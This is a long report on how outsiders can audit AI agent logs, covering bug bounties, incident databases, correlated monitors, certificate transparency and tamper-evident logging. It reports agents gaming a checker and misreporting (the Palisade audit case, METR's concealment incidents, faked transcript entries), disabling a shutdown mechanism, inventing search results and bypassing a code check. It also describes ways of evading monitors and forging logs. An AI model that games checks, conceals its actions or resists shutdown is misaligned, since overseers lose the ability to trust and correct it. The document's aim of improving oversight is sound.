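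At least one request for AI records has succeeded. In March 2025 *New Scientist* reported that it had used UK freedom of information law to obtain ChatGPT conversations that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had held in his official role. The department's decision to release them didn't bind other authorities or settle how the law applies to an agent that reads residents' files.

Exemptions would remove much of such a log. UK authorities can withhold other people's personal data, and they can withhold trade secrets or commercially sensitive material if the public interest favours doing so. A journalist might therefore get the instructions that a council wrote for its benefits agent but none of the claimants' messages. The instructions would be worth having, since an unfair one could affect every claimant. The journalist would still need to know that the agent existed, and the council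 would need to have kept the log. Deleting a record to avoid disclosing it is an offence in the UK once someone has asked for it, but routine deletion before that usually isn't.

### Publishing less, or later

Companies and public bodies don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release the logs behind the test results they announce, with personal details removed and some transcripts open only to independent evaluators. The travel agency would have several options for its customers' runs:

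| What the agency publishes | What outsiders could learn | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every run | How often the agent makes a mistake, including rare ones | Mistakes that redaction has hidden |
| A random sample | How often it makes common mistakes | Rare mistakes |
| The runs behind an incident | How a known mistake happened | Mistakes that nobody reported |
| Every run, after a delay | The same as from every run | The chance to stop a mistake early |

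Publishing only a sample of the logs exposes fewer people, but the sample can easily be too small to catch rare errors. Suppose the agent handles a million cancellations a year and gets one in 10,000 wrong, leaving 100 people in Tom's position. If the agency published 1,000 runs at random, there would be about a 90% chance that they included none of those 100 cases.

The agency would also have to choose the sample at random, because a company that picked which runs to publish could make its agent look more careful than it is. SWE-chat drew on developers who volunteered, and it warns that early adopters may not be typical. Transluce found severe overstatement in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions but in only 0.1% of a set of its own sessions.

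Publishing the runs behind an incident would expose fewer bystanders and give readers a reason to look. But extracts can be hard to check. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR illustrated an agent's typical path into the attack with quotations from three different agents. METR disclosed this, but readers could not follow any one agent from beginning to end. In Tom's case, the agency could publish entries 5 to 10 in order, replacing each name with a consistent placeholder and removing the token and the news about his father.

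Delay protects some secrets better than others. The token in entry 7 might expire within hours, and the developer's instructions would be worth less to a rival once a newer model had replaced the agent. Tom's father's illness would be just as private a year later. Delay also lets mistakes continue. If SWE-bench had held back its runs for a year, outsiders would not have learned until 2026 that Claude 4 Sonnet was looking up answers, after developers had moved on to newer models. The agency should have to set the release date in advance. Otherwise, it could keep postponing the runs it least wanted anyone to read.

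## Whether more readers find more errors: bug bounties and incident databases

Outside readers discovered that agents were looking up answers in SWE-bench, but a few successes don't show how much outside readers usually add or how much work it takes to check their findings. Software security provides better evidence, because many companies offer bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws in the company's products. The company's own staff search the same products, so a bounty gives some idea of what outsiders find that employees don't.

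Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined three years of Google's bounty for its Chrome browser and Mozilla's for Firefox:

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | About $580,000 | About $570,000 |
| Rewards paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average cost per reward | About $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of the patched flaws in security advisories that came from the bounty | 28% | 24% |

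Outsiders therefore found about a quarter of the flaws that the two companies fixed and announced. Each programme cost roughly $190,000 a year, which was good value compared with hiring full-time security researchers, according to the study. SecurityWeek reported that bounties could be two to hundreds of times more cost-effective. Most people who earned a reward had earned only one, so the companies would have struggled to identify and hire them in advance.

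Employees might have found some of these flaws later. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), which studied the same two browsers, points out that a report's value also depends on whether an attacker would have discovered the flaw before the company's experts found and fixed it. Similarly, telling the travel agency that its agent cancels the wrong flights is worth a lot if the fault would otherwise continue for months, but very little if the agency's staff would have noticed it that afternoon.

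### What each extra reader adds

The programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea on 35 bug bounty programmes run through HackerOne, a website that connects companies with security researchers. The number of rewarded flaws in a programme grew in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10. A programme with twice as many researchers therefore had about 2.1 times as many rewarded flaws, so returns did not diminish as the crowd grew.

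Each researcher's returns diminished quickly, though. On the study's fitted curve, researchers reached a second rewarded flaw in a programme only about 28% as often as a first. Later flaws earned higher rewards, but not enough to offset the difficulty of finding them. Maillart and colleagues attribute both results to differences between people. In their account, each researcher finds the flaws that suit their particular skills and habits, then does better by moving to another programme.

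The bug bounty data probably make extra readers look more useful than they are. The data came from rewards, so a researcher who searched for a week and found nothing would not appear in them. Some programmes may also attract more researchers because they have many easy flaws.

The study also found that programmes compete for the same people. In its simplest statistical model, each new programme launched in a month reduced the number of reports to every existing one by about 1.2 that month. Programmes also received fewer reports as they aged. The fitted curve implies that a typical programme received about 40% as many rewarded reports in its tenth week as in its first, and about 16% as many in its hundredth. The travel agency might attract plenty of readers if it were the first company to publish its agent's logs, but if ten thousand companies did so, most of the logs might get no attention.

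### What happened at curl

A bug bounty takes people's time as well as reward money, because somebody has to check every report. curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, has many billions of installations, but only a handful of people receive its private security reports. During 2025 they got more and more reports that the senders had generated with AI and apparently not checked. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a talk by the project's lead developer, gives the example of a report that blamed a nonexistent function and described a crash that did not happen.

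curl ended its bounty on 1 February 2026. The reports kept coming, but they got much better. By April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg's post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), on daniel.haxx.se, and about 15–16% described a real vulnerability, a share at least as high as before the junk began. AI tools had made flaws so cheap to find that people reported them without being paid.

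Plausible reports were harder on the maintainers than the junk had been, because they take longer to assess. In May, Stenberg wrote that his wife had for the first time raised concerns about his working hours (quoted in Willison, 2026). His weekly email of 24 October 2026 described a period when about ten new reports arrived each day. He estimates that each one takes hours to days to handle. At four hours each, ten a day would occupy five people full time.

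curl responded by asking for more readers. Since 26 October it has required people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, as Stenberg (2026) explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. More than 90% of submissions in recent years had been below high severity. Stenberg didn't expect each report to take less work, but he hoped that more people would share it by helping to judge the reports and check the fixes. He accepted that attackers would have slightly longer to exploit a minor flaw.

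Then on 5 November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. They came from OSS-Scanner, a service from Anthropic that uses AI to search important open-source software, as Stenberg (2026) recounted in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The maintainers checked them all, and his blog, daniel.haxx.se, gave their verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
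| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| The reverse of the truth: the suggested fix would have created the vulnerability | 1 |

The scanner had found 41 real problems in some of the most closely examined code in the world. But Stenberg noted that AI tools tend to find problems no user has run into, and he said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when he wrote about them on 18 November.

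An Anthropic employee also used the scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. It could have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer, although Stenberg thought a successful attack unlikely. This is good evidence that a new kind of reader can find a serious error that many others missed. A team that had stopped reading AI-written reports would not have learned of the flaw from this one.

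Log readers could cause the same overload at a travel agency, and the agency could copy some of the remedies. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) made a simple, reproducible test case a condition of payment. The agency could require anyone reporting a fault to identify the log entries that show it. A report that the passenger's name in entry 8 differs from the customer's in entry 3 would take an employee a minute to check.

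### Reporting an agent's faults

Outsiders who find a fault in an AI system often don't know whom to tell, or worry that a developer will take legal action against them for testing it. Some report it to one developer when other companies' systems have the same fault. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a paper with 34 authors that proposes remedies:

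- a standard report that says how to reproduce the fault and, where possible, how often it occurs
- a promise by developers not to sue researchers who follow published rules
- bounties that cover safety faults as well as security flaws
- a coordination centre that passes each report to every company affected and, after a delay, to the public

The centre could pass Tom's complaint on to every other agency running the same agent. FLARE-AI, a working demonstration of such a system, appeared in July 2026. It asks for as few as six pieces of information and prepares a single report for many recipients (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). At launch, it could deliver reports directly to only a few organisations.

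Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a bounty for examples of misbehaving agents from 5 August to 9 September 2025 (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025, *Misalignment Bounty*). Each submission contained a task and a sealed-off computer environment. Palisade ran an agent in each environment, had a language model search the logs for misbehaviour, and then had people review the cases. Nine of the 295 submissions won prizes, worth $3,750 in total.

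In one winning entry, an agent had to audit financial transactions and write a report that an automatic checker would accept. The checker rejected the first report for flagging too few transactions. The agent lowered the threshold for a suspicious payment from 10,000 to 1,000, and then edited the total in the report by hand. When asked afterwards how it had done the task, it answered, "I'm sorry, but I can't share that," but anyone with the log could see both changes.

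The bounty shows that outsiders can think of revealing tests, but it gives little evidence of how often agents misbehave at work. Contributors could adjust a task until the agent did something bad, and the judging criteria included "viral potential". A bounty for errors in real logs would need different rules, and contributors would first need access to the logs.

### What incident databases collect

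Incident databases collect reports after something has gone wrong. The AI Incident Database records harms and near misses from AI systems in use, and anyone can submit a report. The database has been growing faster. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 108 new incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, and 148 in the roundup for May to July.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger collection. Its monitor draws on a database of news articles and, according to the OECD, listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm. An AI-written note explains why each event qualifies. According to one note on the OECD's site, an article counts as a hazard because it discusses how people might misuse AI for spying and fake videos,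 although no harm had yet occurred.

Any count of agent incidents from these sources would be rough, because journalists often call something "AI" without explaining whether it took actions or only wrote text. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists some clear cases, including Incident 1263, in which a group linked to the Chinese state reportedly used Claude Code to automate most of a spying campaign. The entry has 34 reports attached, but the information came from Anthropic, which had discovered the campaign, so they don't amount to 34 independent readings of the evidence.

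News stories also rarely contain enough detail to explain an agent's mistake. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that usually looks up a customer's past orders before giving advice. Sometimes the order system rejects the request because it has received too many, and the agent gives generic advice instead. The log would show the failed look-up, but a customer, or a reporter the customer talks to, would know only that the advice was bad. Tom's case would probably not reach either collection, because a newspaper is unlikely to report one cancelled flight to Lisbon.

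### METR's 44 incidents

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, gives some idea of what people with better access can find. All 44 of its incidents involved an agent that clearly and deliberately acted against its user's intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* says where they came from:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that the companies had shared | 18 |
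| Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies in the assessment, which shared them privately and anonymously | 2 |

All of these incidents began with somebody who could read an agent's run, either at METR or at the company that built the model, and none came from a news story. But access to the companies' private information produced only two incidents that were not already public. Access to the models was more useful. METR judged more than 100 successful solutions in its tests to be cheating, and it included only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review.

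In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. In five, it took steps that could have fooled a user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its log, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all of the incidents. However, this evidence dates from the first months of 2026, and by July agents at OpenAI were faking entries in their own transcripts.

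METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the companies' monitors had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, though the monitors varied in quality. Still, METR can't rule out much worse incidents that the companies missed or withheld. Its agreement let any company leave the assessment silently before approving the release of its private information, and METR wrote that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor important to its conclusions. So two private incidents from four companies are weak evidence that there were few to share.

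### The arithmetic of alerts

Most readers will use AI to flag suspicious runs and then check the flagged ones themselves. Checking gets difficult when harmful runs are rare. Suppose one run in 10,000 is harmful, and the AI flags 95% of harmful runs and 1% of harmless ones. In a million runs, it would flag 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged runs would be harmful. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work.

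If the agency's staff can check only 1,000 alerts, chosen at random, a reader that catches less can be much more useful:

| AI reader | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true | Harmful runs found in 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | About 9 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% | About 74 |
| Two readers of the first kind, counting only runs that both flag | 90 | 100 | 47% | 90 |

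The third row assumes that the two readers make unrelated mistakes and that the second reader checks the first. If staff had to look at every run that either reader flagged, the second would add about five true alerts and almost 10,000 false ones.

*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. A regulator uses AI to detect violations, and a company that is caught can redesign its conduct into a new violation that the regulator must then detect. Below a certain level of investment, more monitoring can give the regulator more work without reducing harm. When too few people are available to review the AI's findings, the rate of false alarms matters as much as how intensively the regulator monitors. The model has not been tested on real regulators, and a travel agent that makes honest mistakes isn't trying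 to evade anyone. But reviewers can be overloaded without anyone having bad intentions, as curl's maintainers were.

Complaints are an easy way to narrow the search. Suppose 1,000 passengers complain about a cancellation and 100 of them are right. The first reader in the table would produce 95 true alerts and only nine false ones from those 1,000 logs. Passengers can complain only if they know something is wrong, so automatic receipts are useful to auditors as well as passengers.

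### Readers with the same blind spots

Two readers that run on the same AI model will probably misjudge many of the same runs. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent readers a group is worth:

effective number of readers = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of readers, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 if the misses are unrelated to 1 if the readers always miss the same things. At a correlation of 0.5, three readers are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, ten are equivalent to about 1.8, and no number is equivalent to more than two. Correlation also affects false alarms. At 0.5, the pair in the table would agree on about 5,000 false alerts instead of 100.

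Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent votes. People can have the same problem. In an older experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than chance would predict, possibly because some cases are hard for everybody.

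Adding one reader with different weaknesses can therefore catch more errors than adding many readers with the same ones. Suppose every reader that uses a certain model misses the same fifth of an agent's errors. A hundred of these readers would still miss that fifth, but adding one person who catches half of the errors they miss would cut the share missed to a tenth.

Published agent logs would probably attract readers who rely on the same few models, which weakens the comparison with older bug bounties. The researchers Maillart and colleagues studied complemented one another because they had different skills. The curl project now gets duplicate reports because several people run the same tools.

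Readers can also miss the same error because they all have the same incomplete record. A thousand people with only the airline's log would probably all miss the mistake in Tom's case, while one person who also had Ana's original message would be much more likely to spot it.

### Why the agent did it

Even a reader who finds the harmful run may not be able to tell why the agent acted as it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, distinguishes a mistake, in which a model causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, in which it knowingly goes against the user's intent. The post lists ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have less sinister explanations.

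In one case, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. The cause was unclear instructions about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first, and the models stopped disabling the mechanism once the instructions were clarified. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 invented web search results because it treated the real ones, which contained planted false claims about Anthropic, as an attempt to manipulate it.

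Some of the explanations would not reassure a user whose files had been deleted. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, took aggressive shortcuts because it was too eager to finish its tasks. But the examples show that the most obvious reading of a log can be wrong.

Investigators can test their reading of a log with re-runs like those Anthropic did after its models' break-ins. In research the post describes, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a software project and save its work. The check blocked the save because the project already had many errors. In 13% of runs, the model got around the check instead of fixing the errors. Its reasoning often included complaints that fixing them would be a lot of work.

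When the researchers reduced the number of errors, the model cheated less, as would be expected if it was avoiding effort. They then let it choose how closely someone would review its work. It did not prefer a narrow review after cheating, as it should have if it was hiding something. The researchers concluded that the model was lazy and found no substantial evidence that it was working against its developers. They acknowledged that it might have recognised the test or been confused by it.

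Besides the model and the transcript, tests like these require a copy of the files as they were at the time. They also take so much work that too many false alarms would make them impractical. Even full access may not reveal the cause. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering in April 2025, the company could say only that several changes "may have played a part", according to Ezell and colleagues.

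In entry 9 of Tom's log, the model reasoned that Ana might have booked under a colleague's name. It may have believed this or produced it as an excuse for finishing the task. The developer could run the task again without the instruction to avoid needless questions. If the agent then stopped to ask Ana, the instruction was probably to blame, and rewriting it might be enough. If the agent still cancelled the flight and found another explanation for the wrong name, the developer would have a more serious problem. The existing log is enough to show that Tom is owed his fare in either case.

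## How outsiders can check that a log is complete: certificate transparency

Tom's claim to his fare depends on a log that the agency wrote and could have changed. If the agency did change it, letting more people read the log would not help, because they would all see the same changed copy. To check the log, they would need something to compare it with, such as the agents' message board that METR's investigators had at OpenAI.

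The internet industry had a similar problem with the companies that vouch for websites, and it responded with certificate transparency. This system of public logs exposes false certificates and lets outsiders check that nobody has rewritten the logs.

### The DigiNotar breach

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The website sends a certificate, a short file that links its address to a cryptographic key. A company called a certificate authority signs the file to vouch for the link. Browsers accept certificates from hundreds of authorities, so one careless or dishonest authority can endanger almost any website.

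In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates (Cloudflare, *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1*, 2025). Some were for Google's websites, and attackers used them to intercept the connections of many people in Iran (Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis, *Uninvited Guests*, 2022). Browsers accepted the certificates because their signatures were valid. Google could not look them up because there was no public list of the certificates that authorities had issued in its name.

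Certificate transparency provides that list. It makes a false certificate hard to hide, though an authority can still issue one. Browsers enforce the system by rejecting certificates that come without proof of submission to public logs. Chrome began requiring this proof for one class of certificate in 2015 and for all new certificates in 2018. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) found that the other major browsers now require it too.

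### How the logs work

The logs rely on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash, here 32 bytes long. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, so a hash can be used to identify a file.

A log's operator combines the hashes in a structure called a Merkle tree. Suppose the log contains four certificates, A, B, C and D. The operator hashes each certificate, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then joins the two results and hashes them again:

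> top hash = H( H( H(A) + H(B) ) + H( H(C) + H(D) ) )

H is the hash function and + means joining two hashes end to end. Changing any certificate would change the top hash. The operator regularly signs and publishes the latest top hash, known as a signed tree head, which commits the operator to the entire contents of the log.

To prove that C is in the log, the operator only has to supply the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B, which together are called an inclusion proof. Anyone with a copy of C can hash it, combine the result with these two hashes and check that the answer matches the signed tree head. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 2^30 entries (about 1.07 billion) needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes in total. Downloading the whole log instead would take about six terabytes, at the average record size reported in *The Invisible Side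 of Certificate Transparency* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2021).

A consistency proof shows that the operator has added entries without changing or removing any. If the log grows from four certificates to eight, the new top hash combines the old top hash with the combined hash of the four new certificates. The operator supplies the hash of the new certificates, and anyone who kept the old signed tree head can check that the two hashes produce the new top hash. The check would fail if the operator had deleted one of the original four certificates.

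When an authority submits a new certificate, the log's operator returns a signed promise to add it to the tree, usually within 24 hours. The authority attaches the promise to the certificate, and browsers look for promises from at least two logs.

Services called monitors then download the new entries and search them for their customers' web addresses. A monitor can tell Google that an authority has issued a certificate for google.com, but only Google knows whether it requested that certificate.

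An operator could still promise to add a certificate and never do it. It could also keep two versions of the tree and show each to different people. Both versions would pass their own consistency proofs, so readers would discover the deception only by comparing signed tree heads with each other.

A browser could detect a broken promise by asking for an inclusion proof, but this would tell the log's operator which websites the user visits. Treitz found no major browser that does this. Google instead checks a sample of promises from Chrome users who have agreed to share them. In a formal analysis, Treitz showed that basic certificate transparency reliably identifies who was responsible for a false certificate only if the log's operator is honest. Treitz also showed that checks like Google's make this assumption unnecessary.

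### Symantec's test certificates

On 14 September 2015 Symantec, then a large certificate authority, issued a preliminary certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Symantec had issued it during an internal test, and it was valid for only one day. Google found the certificate in the public logs and announced it on 18 September in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015).

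Symantec investigated and reported that it had issued 23 test certificates without the website owners' knowledge. Google's staff then found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work", according to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015). Symantec investigated again and found another 164 certificates for 76 addresses, plus 2,458 certificates for addresses that nobody had ever registered. Its first investigation had found less than 1% of the total.

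Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016. In January 2017, a post on a public forum drew attention to additional questionable certificates, according to Silicon Republic's *Google finalises plans to distrust Symantec certificates*. That September, Google announced in *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) that Chrome would stop trusting Symantec's existing system altogether. Chrome did so in stages over several versions, according to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*.

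The case is strong evidence that outsiders with a public log can find what a company's own investigation misses. But Google was an unusually powerful reader. It knew which certificates it had asked for, it had engineers to search the logs, and it made the browser that Symantec's customers depended on.

### Twelve certificates that nobody noticed

Cloudflare runs a free service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up websites. From February 2024 to August 2025, Fina, a small Croatian authority, issued 12 certificates for this address without Cloudflare's permission. All 12 went into public logs. Cloudflare published this timeline, with times in UTC:

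| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 February 2024 | Fina issues the first certificate and revokes it 33 minutes later |
| 26 August 2025 | Fina issues the last one |
| 1 September | Someone posts about a certificate on Hacker News, a technology forum |
| 2–3 September | Two people report the problem through Cloudflare's bug bounty, but its staff misjudge both reports |
| 3 September, 10:59 | Cloudflare's team notices a message on a public mailing list |
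| 3 September, 12:23 | Cloudflare has a first list of nine certificates |
| 4 September | Fina revokes those that are still valid |

The certificates had been accumulating for 18 months, but Cloudflare's team found most of them within 90 minutes of learning about the problem. Cloudflare operates public logs and runs a monitor that warns its customers about false certificates, but the monitor did not send alerts for numerical addresses like 1.1.1.1. Cloudflare also had not turned on alerts for all its own addresses, because it had too many certificates for its staff to review every alert by hand.

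Fina said that it had issued the certificates for internal testing and had destroyed the keys. Cloudflare could not verify this, but it found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's devices don't trust Fina by default, although Microsoft's software did. Cloudflare called the discovery "a lucky one", because most programs that use 1.1.1.1 don't require certificates to be in a public log, so Fina could have left these out.

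Red Sift, a company that sells security monitoring, describes another logged certificate that nobody noticed because nobody was checking the logs. It was for the messaging service jabber.ru, and someone, allegedly German law enforcement, used it to intercept messages.

### Who reads the logs

Most website owners can't read the logs themselves. In 2018 even the smallest adequate set of logs grew by about 28 gigabytes a day, so owners rely on monitors. Li and colleagues searched five monitors for the certificates of 6,000 websites, and none returned a complete list for every site. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024), co-written by some of the same researchers, reports that between 12.6% and 52.3% of the relevant certificates were missing.

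These figures are probably too high for at least one monitor. In the mailing-list discussion *Reliability of Monitors* (Kimura, 2023), Andrew Ayer objected that the researchers had read only the first page of his service's results. He said they had also counted as missing some certificates that no browser would accept, and could not name a valid one that his monitor had missed. Ayer has a commercial interest in the answer, but his objections are specific and he offered to publish the emails.

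Still, the monitors had faults, and nobody had the job of checking them. In a 52-day trial in 2020, Sun and colleagues found 14 likely flaws in six monitors. One monitor treated capital and small letters as different, so an attacker could have hidden a false certificate from its users by writing the address as "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm".

Other readers of the logs were much quicker. Kondracki and colleagues created certificates for 4,657 web addresses that nobody could have guessed and that appeared nowhere except in the logs. Over ten weeks from November 2021, these sites received 1.5 million requests from 31,898 IP addresses. The first visit came an average of 5.9 minutes after a certificate was created, and in some cases after only 12 seconds.

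All the visitors were bots. Many probably belonged to security companies looking for fake versions of well-known websites, but Kondracki and colleagues also identified 105 malicious campaigns that tried to steal data or find weaknesses to exploit. The dates in the logs can also help an attacker. APNIC's *Certifiably vulnerable* (2023) explains that regular renewals show that somebody is maintaining a website and may have installed the latest security updates.

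### What transfers to agents

Agent logs are much less suited to publication than certificates. A certificate is a few kilobytes long, follows a standard format and is meant for every visitor to the website. Tom's log contains a private email, a passport number and a secret token, and other agents' transcripts can run to millions of words and follow no common format. *SoK* (2023), a survey of such systems, points out that certificate transparency has no mechanism for removing sensitive material. A consistency proof would reveal the removal of Tom's email just as it would a cover-up.

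A certificate also contains its website's address, so the website's owner knows what to search for and can recognise a false certificate. Entry 9 contains only a booking reference. Tom would recognise the reference, but he would first have to know that an agent was involved and that it kept a log.

The mathematics can't replace his knowledge, either. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) notes that auditors can prove that a log's operator deleted an entry, while monitors can only find certificates that look suspicious. Likewise, a proof could show that the agency had not changed entry 9 since recording it, but it could not show that the cancellation was a mistake.

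### Publishing fingerprints without the contents

The log's entries can stay private, because the proofs need only hashes. The agency could publish just a signed top hash every few minutes. If Tom complained, it could give him the entries about his booking with their inclusion proofs. He or his representative could then check that the entries matched what the agency had committed to before it knew about the complaint.

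Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built and tested a system of this kind. It records each action an agent proposes, any checks and approvals, what the software actually ran and the result. Each entry contains the hash of the previous one. The system groups every 100 entries into a Merkle tree and posts a 32-byte hash for each group on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company can rewrite. It encrypts each entry under a separate key, so an operator can show an auditor three entries out of a thousand without exposing the rest.

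The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 actions in four ways, at ten positions each, and measured how often each layer of protection revealed it:

| Tampering | Ordinary log | Chain of hashes | Chain and Merkle trees | With public hashes as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
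| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone could not protect the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. Two versions of a log can each be internally consistent, so only a published hash shows that one of them is not the original. These results follow from the mathematics, and the test used artificial activity.

The full system took about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes of storage per action. Publishing the hashes would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 actions on a cheap blockchain, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. These prices are projections from a test network, and blockchain fees vary a lot. If the travel agency handled a million cancellations a year with ten log entries each, it would pay about $230 a year at the cheaper rate, so cost would be a weak reason to refuse.

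It may not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a log or timestamping service run by a third party may be simpler and cheaper if both sides have agreed to trust it. The agency and the airline could write that agreement into their contract. A blockchain is more useful to someone like Tom, who has never agreed with the agency on whom to trust.

However, the design would give Tom less than he needs. It deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because developers may forbid customers to log it, so Tom would get the call that cancelled his flight but not the explanation about a colleague's name. Each key also opens a whole entry, so unless the agency stored the token separately, it could not show him the look-up in entry 7 without revealing the token. If the agency lost the contents or refused to open them, the published hash would prove only that a record had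 existed.

### Entries that nobody wrote

These proofs cover only what the agency has recorded. If its software had never written entry 8, the published hashes would still match the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their system's goals.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the harness, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools, wrote the log. They added a chain of hashes to the log of aider, a programming tool, and then made the tool write false logs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain of hashes passed as valid in all 28 runs.

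Harnesses can also leave things out of a log when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used programming harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection. It dropped replies for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs, and the resulting logs looked complete.

Careful readers often can't tell whether a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 logs and asked three AI models whether anyone had changed them. Two of the models flagged 49% of the altered logs. The third flagged 85%, but it also flagged 42% of the unaltered ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs.

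*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented company. The company claims that a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends to outsiders. The agent's log shows three such emails, and the log's signatures are valid. But the company's mail gateway, the server that all outgoing email passes through, shows four.

Zhao also proves that better signatures would not help. Suppose the agent sends two approved emails and records both. If it also sends an unapproved one without recording it, the log is the same, so an auditor who reads only the log has to reach the same verdict in both cases. The auditor therefore can't safely confirm the company's claim even when it is true.

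An auditor can disprove the claim with one email that the agent sent without approval, provided that the record of approvals is complete. Confirming the claim is harder, because the auditor needs a record that would have shown any unapproved email, and the agent must not write that record.

### Comparing two records

Dai and colleagues tested this remedy by placing a second recorder outside the harness. It logged the messages between the harness and the model, the programs the harness ran and the files that changed. They then compared the two records to find events missing from the harness's log and entries that appeared only in that log, which had been invented or altered.

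| Test | Altered logs found | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| New runs, with all the rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Runs in five log formats, with some rules added after reading the logs | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |

The second row overstates the method's precision. With only the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand, the method wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs. The first row is a fairer test. In that row's 84 logs, the comparison also revealed 15 from which SWE-agent had actually dropped tool calls.

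The researchers then gave an AI model the rules and asked it to add false entries that would pass. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same log succeeded, because the rules checked only whether the sentence had appeared before. A one-line fix that allowed each sentence to count only once stopped all 50 attempts in the next round, but it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs in one format.

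An outside record can also contain false information. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the model saw the result, so the record of messages between the harness and the model contained the same false result. The record of the programs showed the change in all 11 runs in which a software test had failed.

The method also depends on the person running the second recorder being honest. To check the recorder, Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's copies of 708 calls to the model, and every one matched. This is encouraging, but all the runs were programming tasks of at most seven minutes, and customers may not always be able to get such copies.

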